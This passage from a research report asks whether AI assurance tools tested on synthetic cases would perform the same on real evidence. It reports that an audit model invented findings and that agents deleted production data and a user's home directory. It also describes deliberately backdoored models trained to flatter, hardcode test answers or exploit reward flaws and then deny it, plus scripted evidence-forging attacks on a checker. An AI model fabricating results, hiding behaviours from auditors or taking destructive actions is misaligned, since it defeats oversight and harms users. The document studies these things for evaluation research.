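The error bars in the previous section show how a tool would probably do on more cases of the same kind. They cannot show transfer, the degree to which a result on synthetic cases holds on real ones, because real evidence packages are different. Defects are rarer in them, and are often not the ones a test designer would plant. Some differences make a tool look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

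### Traces of the generator

An artefact is a feature of a synthetic case that comes from how the case was generated and has no counterpart in real records. An artefact that correlates with the expected verdict helps a tool reach that verdict. Suppose a script deletes the limit from Veldmar's delegation but leaves the label "Limit:" empty. A tool could get every such case right by looking for empty labels. At a real insurer, someone who forgot to set a limit would probably not have typed the label either, so the tool would miss the gap.

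Planted defects can also share a recognisable style that a tool could imitate, which is rare among real defects. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested a language model on documents containing planted phrases, some of them absurd, such as "dolphin choir". When the model received many documents at once, it found 4 of the 144 planted phrases and invented others that appear in none of the documents. The invented phrases were absurd in the same way as the planted ones. For example, the model reported "disco dance" for a document that contained "volcano dance". It had apparently inferred what kind of answer was expected. Comparing its phrases with the planted ones exposed the inventions, but a test that only counted findings per document could have credited them.

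An artefact can also look like a defect and cause false alarms, as happened in the audit-document test by Boston and colleagues. That test is also a good example of what a synthetic design can expose.

### The audit-document testbed

Boston and colleagues tested a method for monitoring AI agents that do audit work. Their agent searched for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owed at the end of the year but left out of its accounts. A data generator wrote ten linked files, such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of them, it also produced a version with exactly one planted error. The agent processed both versions for these 100 companies and only the clean version for the other 20, for a total of 220 runs.

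There were five types of error: a wrong total, a wrong unit price, quantities that differ between documents, supplier details that differ, and dates in an impossible order. Each type had four difficulty levels, from large discrepancies to barely detectable ones, with five bundles for each combination of type and difficulty. A separate program confirmed that every planted error was in its intended place.

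Boston and colleagues knew the agent had two faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The agent found none of the 100 errors. The researchers were testing what eight automatic monitors could detect from the agent's activity records, and they expected the monitors to respond differently to clean and defective runs.

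The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern was the same with and without planted errors. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 per run. It checks whether the data the agent extracts is in the document, and an agent that looks for invoice fields in a bank statement fails this check whether or not the statement contains an error.

Boston and colleagues conclude that the agent's faults hid the planted errors. This is plausible, but they did not confirm it by running a repaired agent on the same bundles. The monitors might have missed the errors even with a working agent. The same run would also have tested their prediction that one monitor's findings would drop to almost none after a repair.

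If the agent had reported "no findings" on a real client's documents, this would have looked like good news. With the synthetic evidence, the researchers knew that 100 bundles contained an error, so they could see that the agent had failed. The paired clean runs also let them see that the monitors' alarms were unrelated to the errors, which they could not have learned from unlabelled client files.

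The design also produced a misleading result. An automatic sorting step sent the 243 most serious findings to human reviewers and the rest to automatic tracking, but 220 of the 243 resulted from a mistake in the simulator. It had counted the stray system files mentioned earlier as documents. A monitor that compares the number of documents a bundle declares with the number the agent processed therefore flagged a mismatch, although the agent had processed all ten real documents.

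Boston and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and report that excluding that monitor leaves 23 findings for humans out of 10,233. Yet in their discussion they still describe the alarm as evidence that the system dropped documents between two stages, and they take its regularity, exactly one alarm per run, as confirmation of a structural defect. But a fault in the simulator would be just as regular, because the same simulator prepared every bundle. Comparing clean and defective runs could not expose the fault either, because the stray files affected both, so someone had to check what the monitor was counting.

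The researchers tested five errors at four difficulty levels, but the agent found none of them, so the results also could not show which errors are hard to find.

### Records that are too tidy and too few

Synthetic documents are usually cleaner than real ones, partly because designers deliberately remove flaws. Huang and colleagues, for example, limited common errors and ambiguities in their fictional audit files. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, describes a pipeline for synthetic documents that discards any with a broken layout, tables without headers or units, or inconsistent figures. This filter makes sense for the benchmark, which uses the synthetic documents only for development, but an assurance tool has to handle the kind of document that the filter discards.

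Ratings of realism may not show when synthetic documents are tidier than real ones. *Beyond Tables* (2026) had a language model rate synthetic documents for varied vocabulary, logical consistency, coherence and faithfulness to the type of document, and five graduate students rated a sample of 50 on the same criteria. The ratings were high, but three of the four criteria reward good writing, and a real evidence package might contain a badly scanned invoice and a policy that three people drafted in different years.

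Ahuja expects tidiness to inflate scores, which would make a tool's score on synthetic documents an upper limit on its score on real ones. For assurance tools, the largest effect is probably on false alarms. In a tidy case, the only inconsistency is the planted defect. Veldmar's real delegation, however, might name "claims-agent-07" while the log, written by another supplier's software, records "svc_claims7", with only an administrator's spreadsheet linking the two names. A tool that reports every mismatch would score perfectly on the synthetic package but reject most of the insurer's real ones. Since defects are rare in practice, nearly all its alarms would be false.

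Designers can add some mess deliberately. In one of Ahuja's tasks, a model has to check the parties to an investment against a list of 36 names. The list includes near-misses that differ only in a company's legal suffix ("BV" instead of "NV") or the transliteration of a surname. The models were right about 98% of the time, but the test included only the variations the designer thought of. Language models also introduce errors, such as the mismatched names and ticket numbers in Flynt's comparison, but these are not necessarily the mistakes clerks and ageing software make.

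Synthetic packages are also small. Veldmar's has six records, the audit bundles have ten, and the fictional companies of Huang and colleagues average 179 files. A real investigation can involve far more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the days around it, which makes about 2.4 billion pairs of records that could contradict each other. A tool can read six records in full, but with 70,000 it has to choose which ones to read, and a test on small packages doesn't check how well it chooses. The model in *When Auditors Fabricate* invented its findings when it had many documents to read at once, so success on a few documents may not predict success on a large collection.

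### One defect per case

Planting one defect in each synthetic case helps testers see which checks work, but a real package can have several defects. If Veldmar's delegation has expired and someone has also altered the log, a tool that stops at the first problem will report only one of them. Testers cannot catch this flaw using cases with only one defect.

Defects can also hide each other, which a test with only one defect per case cannot show. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) describes such a test in a neighbouring field. Its program reads a company's usage records for an AI assistant and diagnoses why employees are not taking it up. The program sorts employees into five stages, from those who have access but have never used the assistant to those who rely on it continuously, and warns about certain patterns in the group. Young tested it on six simulated groups of 167 employees, each observed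 for 149 days. One group was healthy and the other five had one problem each. The program diagnosed all six correctly.

In one of the simulated groups, people use the assistant regularly but only for short tasks, and the program recommends redesigning their workflow. In another, people attempt longer tasks and mostly fail, and the program recommends training. The program warns of failure only if at least 75% of the relevant employees have too low a success rate and no more than 90% of them have too few long sessions. The second condition keeps shallow use from being counted as failure.

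If a group's members used the assistant only briefly and usually failed, more than 90% of them would have too few long sessions, so the warning about failure would not appear. The program would probably diagnose shallow use and recommend a new workflow to people who also need training. The test could not show this because no simulated group had both problems. Young says that real groups plausibly have several problems at once, alongside reorganisations, seasonal changes and staff turnover, and lists mixed groups as future work.

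Young also made the healthy group unusually healthy to provide a clear contrast. About 25% of its members reached the two deepest stages, compared with roughly 2% of users in the published figures Young cites. Most real groups would be much closer to the shallow-use group, where diagnosis is hardest.

### Templates that a tool can learn

A tool can score well by learning how a designer builds cases. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether an AI agent notices that it is not allowed to see all the evidence. Each of the 72 tasks has six documents, one of which contains a fact that can change the answer. In one task, the agent must say whether a company purchase should go ahead. The documents it may read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted memo records an uninsured liability that would lead anyone who saw it to block the purchase. Another document, a progress tracker,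 includes a note that it omits restricted material. The agent should therefore report that its evidence is incomplete and say what is missing.

The main measure, similar to an overclaim rate, is the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent gives an answer that looks complete and does not correctly report the gap. A simple program that answers from the visible documents and never mentions gaps scored 100%, the worst possible result. In preliminary runs on the purchase tasks, Claude Haiku scored 28.6% (6 of 21) and GPT-4o scored 4.8% (1 of 21), while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0%. All five models scored 0% on a second set of tasks, about compliance audits. Tallam warns that the models' ranking is unreliable because they ran through different software.

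The 72 tasks come from 18 templates, each with four random seeds. Tallam acknowledges that a model, or the software around it, could memorise the patterns of hidden evidence without getting better at judging completeness in general. The task design suggests this might be easy. The evidence is incomplete in the 58 tasks where the agent can't read the deciding document, and complete in the 14 where it can. If access to the other five documents never changes, a program could judge completeness perfectly by counting the documents it can open. Even a program that called every task incomplete would be right on 81%. Counting wouldn't work in a real company, where nobody can say in advance how many documents a complete set contains.

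A developer who keeps adjusting a tool's prompt until the score improves may overfit it to the templates without noticing, even if the tool was never trained on the cases. Tallam suggests more varied wording, more scenarios and different arrangements of the evidence, which would make overfitting harder. He also says that a strong result shows competence only on a "cleanly specified version of the problem", because the benchmark leaves out messy formatting, inconsistent names and documents of uncertain origin.

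### The same language model on both sides

If one language model writes the cases and also powers the tool, the two may share blind spots. The model will write fake approvals that it rates as plausible, so the tool may accept them. The model is also unlikely to generate some kinds of defect, and the tool may overlook those same defects in real records. The bias could also go the other way, if the tool detects inserted text because it matches the model's own phrasing.

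*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a language model to write 36 errors into a scientific paper produced by an AI agent. Machine-learning researchers then had an hour to look for errors, and one group could question AI audit agents. If the same model edits the paper and runs the audit agents, the agents could help reviewers partly because they are familiar with that model's edits.

It is unclear how much of an advantage models have in practice when a model from the same family generated the documents. In AIReg-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini wrote all the documents, but a Google model came closest to the experts, and OpenAI's own models finished second and last. This suggests that models from the generator's family have no overwhelming advantage, but the benchmark cannot measure a small one because a single model wrote every document. Ahuja's script-written documents avoid this problem. Designers who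 need natural prose could generate it with models from several companies and report the scores separately.

### Context outside the package

The meaning of a record often depends on things nobody wrote down. Suppose Veldmar's head of claims is away every August and her deputy approves payments under an arrangement that all the staff know about. An auditor who finds the deputy's name on an approval can ask someone, and may conclude that the authority was genuine but poorly documented. In a synthetic case there is nobody to ask, and no unwritten arrangements exist unless the designer invents them. A tool that does well on synthetic cases may therefore flag ordinary local habits as breaches in real evidence.

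Real data can close only part of the gap between synthetic and real evidence. Huang and colleagues found that statistics from real audit files gave them a better starting point than values from a language model or public sources, though they judged this informally. The statistics cover financial ratios, features of the records, and summaries of accounting entries and unpaid bills. They make the amounts more realistic but don't describe how people in a company work around its rules.

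The benchmark also skips some of the decisions that need the most context. The AI agent receives an audit plan, a list of assessed risks, and a template that specifies which checks to perform. In a real audit, someone first has to decide which risks matter for the particular company. Even with these decisions already made, the best of the eleven models passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt and only 44% on all eight attempts. Because the conditions were favourable, the failures are stronger evidence about real work than the passes.

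### Defects nobody thought to plant

A test can contain only the defects that its designer has imagined. Young found several important omissions in the adoption program. The usage records show whether an employee used the assistant and whether the task succeeded, but not what happened to the result. If a group accepted everything the assistant produced without checking it, the records would show many completed tasks and few interruptions, and the program would rate this group more favourably than any other kind of failing group. The program could also miss a group that always discards the assistant's answers.

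An evidence package can contain a valid approval even when the approver had no time to review the payment. An officer at Veldmar might approve every payment within two seconds of receiving it, and each package would still show a genuine signature, an officer with the right authority, and an amount within the limit. A tool that checks only whether an approval exists would pass all of these packages, and a test that covers only missing approvals would not reveal the weakness.

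Young chose not to simulate a group that never checks the assistant's work because no published figures show how common this behaviour is among users of AI agents. A simulation would only have confirmed that the program could recover figures Young had invented. The six existing groups have a milder version of this weakness, because Young developed the problems and the thresholds for detecting them together. Young says the correct diagnoses show only that the program can distinguish the problems it was designed to distinguish.

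### Evidence producers who adapt

A synthetic case stays the same however often a tool rejects it, but a company or an AI agent that produces real evidence can learn what the tool accepts. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran a synthetic test of VeriWeave, their program that checks evidence before an agent may act, using seven kinds of attack. In one, the agent hides official-sounding policy language in a source that has no authority. None of the attacks obtained an approval that the answer key ruled out, but the researchers scripted them all in advance, so no attacker could respond to a rejection by trying something else.

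A real attacker could exploit VeriWeave, which gives each piece of evidence a trust score based on features such as its signature, age, source authority and references to policy. On synthetic evidence, the score ranked an acceptable item above an unacceptable one about 98% of the time. If references to policy raise the score, an attacker who discovers this will add them to everything. VeriWeave can also issue a certificate that lists the missing evidence and shows which changes would alter the decision. This helps an employee who forgot to attach a document, but a dishonest employee could use it to learn what to forge.

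Employees may also adapt to a measure without forging anything. Young cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. Staff who know their company tracks their use of an assistant can open it every day without relying on it. Young thinks sustained use with successful results is harder to fake than simple activity, but not impossible.

The same could happen to Veldmar without any dishonesty. Suppose the insurer starts using a tool that rejects every delegation without a limit, and staff who are tired of rejections set up their form to fill in 5,000 euros automatically. Missing limits would disappear from the real packages, but some of the new limits would be wrong. The tool's detection rate for missing limits might still be accurate, but Veldmar's packages would no longer have that defect.

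## Studies that compare synthetic and real performance

To measure how well synthetic results predict real performance, researchers have to compare the same tool's scores on synthetic and real cases. Hardly anyone has done this for AI assurance tools, because real cases with known defects are scarce. In the closest study, researchers trained a small language model on synthetic assurance cases and tested it on the records of a real audit. Most of the other evidence comes from computer security and software testing, where researchers have planted defects for decades and have sometimes checked whether the scores predicted performance on real defects.

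### Synthetic assurance cases and a real audit

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* studies assurance cases for PATROLIoT, a system of sensors and cameras that watches rural areas for wildfires. Catalink, the small company behind PATROLIoT, must show that it complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The researchers had a language model search the product's technical documents and write assurance cases from them. They made about 2,700 pairs of statements from 40 of these cases, which covered four of the Act's requirements. In some pairs, the first statement supported the second, as evidence supports a claim. In the others, the researchers had matched a statement with an unrelated claim. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

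The researchers tested BERT on pairs made from an independent auditor's records on three other requirements. The records contained the auditor's comments, the company's replies and the gaps the auditor found. BERT classified 88% of the pairs correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on real audit records, and on synthetic pairs that a language model wrote without seeing the product's documents. A second version of the test included the steps of the argument between the two statements.

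| Training data for BERT | Accuracy, two statements only (24 pairs) | Accuracy, with the steps between (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from the product's documents | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, without the product's documents | – | 0.70 |
| Real audit records | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The test had only 24 pairs. An accuracy of 0.88 means 21 correct answers, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 69% to 96%. The pairs come from only three requirements and probably aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The advantage of using the product's documents is also uncertain, because the difference between 0.83 and 0.70 is four pairs. If two equally good models disagreed on only four pairs, one of them would be right on all four about one time in eight.

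The paper attributes the low score for real training data to a severe shortage of real examples. Because the comparison is between thousands of synthetic pairs and a small number of real ones, it doesn't show that synthetic records are better than real ones. BERT also learned from PATROLIoT's documents and then assessed an audit of the same product, so it may have benefited from familiar vocabulary that it wouldn't find in another company's records.

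The test's labels are also in some doubt. The product owner at Catalink, who is a co-author, reviewed a sample of the models' predictions and agreed with only 42% of those from the best version. The other possible answers were "no" and "unsure", so the remaining 58% weren't necessarily wrong, but such low agreement is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 88%.

The study found that synthetic data can be useful for training a model. It did not test what a test designer wants to know, which is whether a tool that scores 88% on synthetic cases will score about the same on real ones. A larger test would not have changed that. The researchers would have had to hold back some synthetic pairs from training, score the model on them, and compare that score with its score on the audit records.

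### Intrusion detection on a simulated air base

Intrusion detection systems monitor a network or a computer's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of an attack. Their developers have much the same problem as developers of assurance tools. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, and nobody has labelled the attacks in it. In 1998 and 1999, the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT therefore used funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build a simulated air force base. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes software that imitated hundreds of users who browsed the web, sent email and logged in to other machines. The evaluators attacked the base themselves, so they knew the time and target machine of each attack.

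In 1999, eight research groups received three weeks of training data and then two weeks of test data containing 201 attacks of 58 types. The best four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with no more than ten false alarms a day.

In the one check on the 1998 results, the Air Force Research Laboratory ran some of the systems in real time. Lippmann and colleagues report that detection rates were similar for the systems and attacks included in both tests. But the Air Force also used a test network, with only four hours of traffic. The agreement is evidence that the scores didn't depend on one laboratory's set-up, but not that they would hold on a working base.

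*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) is a long critique of the evaluation. McHugh's main complaint was that the evaluators had never shown that a detector would raise false alarms at the same rate on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks are full of malformed but harmless packets, and as far as he could tell the simulation left these out. The simulated base also carried little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that he examined, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, ten a day on the simulated base could be a hundred or more in that building.

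McHugh also objected to the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 attempts to disable a service and 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses. Probes were by far the most common attack in practice, so an overall detection rate on this mix was unlikely to match any rate in real use. He was unsure whether the artificial conditions mattered ("perhaps and perhaps not"), but argued that the evaluators had to show that they didn't.

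Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that they did. They wrote a detector that they considered too simple to work. It reads one byte from the first packet of each incoming connection and raises an alarm if the byte's value never appeared in training. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in ten days, which would have put it among the best systems in the original evaluation.

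Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server. The one-byte detector now found none of the 177 attacks. In the simulation, all outside visitors came from 29 addresses, so a new address usually meant an attack. The real server had visitors from 24,924 addresses, and by the end of training the detector had probably seen every possible value of the byte.

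They ran five more serious detectors on both kinds of traffic.

| Detector | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | Share of detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 41 | 32% |
| LERAD | 87 | 30 | 34% |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 | 45% |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 | 26% |
| SPADE | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| One-byte detector | 79 | 0 | 0% |

The first five detectors all lost more than half of their detections, but their ranking did not change. The simulated data would therefore have been enough to choose correctly between them, but a prediction based on it of how many attacks NETAD would catch would have been wrong by a factor of three. Scaling all the scores by the same factor would not have corrected them, because PHAD kept almost half its detections and ALAD only a quarter.

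The one-byte detector didn't fit the pattern, because it would have come third on the simulated traffic but came last on the mixed traffic. So the ranking held only among tools with some real ability to detect attacks, and users can't identify those tools from the scores alone.

Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection was plausible. For example, they counted a detection as implausible if the detector flagged an attack on a public web server only because the visitor's address was new, since web servers get new visitors all the time. They judged 48% of NETAD's detections plausible on the simulated traffic and 67% on the mixed traffic. They admit that the criteria are somewhat subjective, but an assurance tool that gives reasons for its verdicts could be judged the same way.

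The attacks in the mixed traffic were still simulated, so the study measures how realistic background traffic changes a detector's score, not how well the detector performs against real attackers. The real traffic all came from one server and contained some unlabelled real attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests that Mahoney and Chan found by hand. Training on these attacks could have lowered the detection rates. Four of the five detectors were Mahoney and Chan's own, but if anything this makes the results more credible, because the new data made their tools look worse.

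Researchers kept using the data after the critiques because there was little else that everyone could share. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, found many of the known artefacts again with a different program and reported that researchers still used the data widely. A popular set of synthetic evidence cases might also stay in use long after people learn about its flaws.

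### Static analysers and the Juliet test suite

A static analyser searches source code for weaknesses without running the program. The best-known synthetic test for these tools is Juliet, a suite of about 64,000 C and C++ cases developed by the US National Security Agency, which covers 118 types of weakness. According to *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), each case contains both a vulnerable function and a corrected version. Pairing an intact evidence package with a defective copy follows the same design.

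*ROMEO* (2021) describes Juliet's labels as correct "almost by definition", while collections of real vulnerabilities have labelling problems because researchers have to extract the vulnerabilities from public databases through a complicated process. If an analyser scores 80% on Juliet and 50% on real vulnerabilities, wrong labels in the real collection may explain part of the gap. Real evidence packages would have the same problem, given how often legal experts disagreed about the documents in AIReg-Bench.

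*Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) found that static analysers did very badly on Juliet's buffer overflows (errors in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory), as earlier studies had. The suite includes 116 variants of this weakness. Juliet's small functions might still make tools look better than they are. The 2026 study used only the simplest of Juliet's structural variants, and its samples averaged 38.5 lines. *REEF* (2023), which presents a way to collect real vulnerabilities, says that synthetic benchmarks follow prescribed patterns and cannot represent the complexity of real ones.

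A tool's real score can therefore be higher than its synthetic one. Ahuja's expectation that tidy documents inflate scores is reasonable for documents that resemble ordinary ones, but a suite that tries to cover every variant gives rare variants as much weight as common ones. A tool that handles the common variants well could score low on such a suite and do better on real code. The same could happen with evidence cases if a designer planted every conceivable kind of forged signature, since most companies will never see a forged signature.

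Many users care more about how tools rank than about their scores. *On the combination of static analysis for software security assessment* (2021) used Juliet to compare analysers for a real e-government project, which makes sense only if the best tool on Juliet is also among the best on the project's own code. The 2018 study gives some reason to doubt this. It also tested analysers on a set of very short generated programs, and the best tool depended on whether the study counted the whole set or only part of it. If the ranking can change within one synthetic set, it could easily change between Juliet and real code.

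*When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) looks at transfer more directly, though for machine-learning classifiers rather than conventional analysers. The researchers trained classifiers on Juliet to see whether the training would carry over to real programs. They first had difficulty finding suitable real programs, then began by testing a classifier on the exact locations of the known bugs. This is a sensible first step, because a classifier that fails there will also fail on a whole program, but it is much easier than the task a user faces.

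### Mutants and real software faults

The same question arises in mutation testing, which scores a test suite by how many small planted changes it detects. Researchers there have spent longer studying whether suites that catch more of the changed programs (mutants) also catch more real faults.

Early studies mostly supported using mutants in place of real faults, according to the review in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018). One experiment found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors and failures. Another compared mutants, real faults and hand-planted faults, and concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well a test suite detects real faults. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) also cites several studies that found mutants to be valid substitutes, but notes that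 some mutants always behave exactly like the original program. No test can detect these, so they lower the score of even a perfect test suite.

Artificial faults give worse results when researchers use them to choose between tools. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) studied programs that rank the lines of a faulty program by how likely they are to contain the fault. Earlier work had compared these techniques mainly on artificial faults. Pearson and colleagues checked ten published claims that one technique was better than another. On artificial faults, seven of the ten held up statistically, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. On 310 real faults from six programs, every claim was either false or involved a difference too small to matter. They concluded that artificial faults are not useful for predicting which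 technique will work best on real ones.

The small differences between techniques probably explain much of this. Most were nearly tied on artificial faults, so a slight change in the kind of fault could reorder them. In the DARPA data, by contrast, NETAD detected more than twenty times as many attacks as SPADE, so only a very large artefact could have reversed their order.

A third use of mutants is to decide which tests to run first. Patterson and colleagues, whose study is mentioned in the 2018 paper, concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults here. One possible reason, according to the 2018 paper, is that mutants might be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are. Planted defects in evidence packages could easily have the same flaw. A script that removes a random record from each package will spread the gaps evenly over all types of record,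 while in a real company most gaps might come from one department that never files its approvals.

Recent work still relies on mutants but is more careful about what they show. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts that mutants are valid in many settings, but warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms or data structures. The researchers observe how a test behaves on a mutant, and they describe the claim that it would behave the same way on a real defect as an interpretation.

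The question is more open for AI systems themselves. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says that no earlier work had systematically checked whether mutants of deep-learning programs resemble real faults. It also explains that such a check is difficult because real faults are hard to reproduce. In one attempt, researchers reproduced only 52% of the real faults they took from curated collections. This leaves only the easily reproduced faults for comparison, and they may not be typical of real faults either.

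### Language models with planted behaviours

Some researchers plant the defect in the AI system itself instead of in its records. They train a language model to have a hidden tendency and to deny it, then check whether an auditor can find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the tendency was to exploit flaws in the reward signal used in training. Three of four teams of human auditors found it without being told what to look for. This was encouraging, but the experiment used only one model, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

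In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, one version of the model learned from chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it appeared. They then trained two copies of each version not to confess, one with a weaker method and one with a stronger method.

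An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model. It could chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having the audited model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format, from varied openings that another model writes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the models trained on documents, where the success rate was above 80%. On the models trained on chats with the stronger concealment, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse.

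Tools that read a model's internal activity also did better than plain chat on some models and worse on others. On the document-trained models with weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment, they were on average 3.5 points worse than chat. A developer who had tested on only one kind of model would have recommended or rejected the tools depending on which kind it was.

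The raw-text tool's success may be partly an artefact of how the test models were trained. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour will tend to write more of them when asked to continue a text. A behaviour that arises unintentionally in ordinary training would usually have no such documents behind it. A similar problem affected the models that give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the hidden behaviour. Exposing training data in this way is useful in a real audit only if the real training data has such an obvious pattern.

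Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arise naturally and more diffusely. They trained the behaviours in explicitly and narrowly, and earlier research suggests that this leaves clear traces inside a model. The original model, Llama 3.3 70B, also had quirks of its own, and agents got no credit for reporting them. Since nobody knows which training method produces problems most like those of future models, the researchers recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

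Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence in a stand-alone test and still not help the agent that used it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers. A tool pointed to features of the model's activity related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Similarly, an evidence checker could correctly flag an expired delegation and still fail in practice if the auditor who reads its report doesn't see why it matters. The researchers expect that this gap between stand-alone results and practical use may narrow with more capable agents, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models.

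### When the ranking or the score carried over

| Comparison | Did the ranking of tools hold? | Did the scores hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detectors, one simulated network to another | Not reported | Roughly |
| Intrusion detectors, simulated to mixed traffic | Yes for five, no for the one-byte detector | No, they fell by more than half |
| Fault localisation, artificial to real faults | No | Not the question studied |
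| Auditing tools, one way of planting behaviours to another | No | No, average success fell from 51.3% to 22.2% |

Scores stayed roughly the same only between two tests that were both simulations. These few studies, from different fields, do not support treating a synthetic detection rate as a real one. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Intrusion detectors did much worse on more realistic traffic, while Juliet may be harder than ordinary code for some tools.

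Rankings did somewhat better, and seem most likely to hold when the gaps between tools are large and no tool owes its score to an artefact. If one assurance tool scores 90% on a synthetic test and another scores 40%, the test is probably a useful guide to which to buy, as long as someone has looked at how the better one reaches its verdicts. If the scores are 90% and 87%, the fault-localisation study suggests ignoring the difference.

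A designer without real cases can still get some evidence of whether a ranking of tools will hold on real records, by building a second synthetic set with a different generator and checking whether the ranking stays the same. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher who had compared techniques for finding words in recordings. Moshier found that the results were generally invalid because they changed with a different set of recordings, and that they became stable only when the collection was much larger. If the ranking changes between two synthetic sets, there is little reason to trust it on real records. Even if it stays the same, the two generators could share a flaw, such as delegations that always follow the same layout, which only a comparison with real records would reveal.

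## Tying synthetic cases to real deployments

Even without many labelled real records, researchers can learn something about whether results from synthetic cases transfer to real deployments. Anyone can compare synthetic cases with published accounts of real failures. With help from auditors or a company, researchers can also check whether the cases look real, plant some of them in a live process, or try a method on a real system. Approaches that can show more usually need more access.

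### Rebuilding public incidents

In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov ran the same program on synthetic scenarios and on public accounts of three real incidents, which is the approach that needs the least access. He left out companies' own production records because he could not share them and had no ethics approval in place.

The program checks seven properties of a decision, the eight from DEMM-Bench with the actor and the actor's authority merged. A property the records fully establish counts as 1, a partly established one as 0.5 and a missing one as 0. The average is the completeness score. Nobody can recover a language model's reasoning, but it always counts as 1 because Solozobov substitutes a description of what the agent knew and was allowed to do. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean the records explain why the agent acted.

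He generated 140 scenarios, 20 for each of the seven set-ups in the table.

| Who decides | Within one platform | Across several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| An agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Conventional software | 100% | – |

Solozobov calls this range of 53.6% to 100% "implementation behaviour, not external validation". He wrote the generator and the scoring rules, and both incorporate his own theory of how agents lose evidence. The rules give lower scores to the set-ups that his theory predicts will do badly, so the ranking in the table follows from the design.

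The same dependence affects his estimate of how misleading the mere presence of a record can be. A rule that accepts any well-formed log of an agent's reasoning would accept every scenario, but the records fully established the actor and its authority in only 19.3%. He reports the 80.7-point difference as overclaiming. That figure also depends on someone treating such a log as proof of authority, which the designers of these logs don't suggest.

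The real incidents are more informative. In July 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database. In August 2025, a user of the Cursor coding tool reported on a forum that its agent had issued a command to delete the user's home directory. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code wiped the systems of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, along with two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator later restored from backups. All three accounts establish who acted and what the agent did. They partly establish the agent's inputs and the state afterwards, and they lack the policy and the agent's permissions:

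```
(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 7 = 57.1%
```

This is 14 points below the 71.1% for the matching synthetic set-up, one agent working across several platforms. Almost the whole gap comes from one property, a record of the agent's permissions and configuration, which the generator gives every synthetic case and none of the public accounts has. Each of the seven properties is worth 14.3 points, and the two groups score nearly the same on the other six combined. A test designer could therefore leave the permissions out of some of the intact cases and change the expected verdict.

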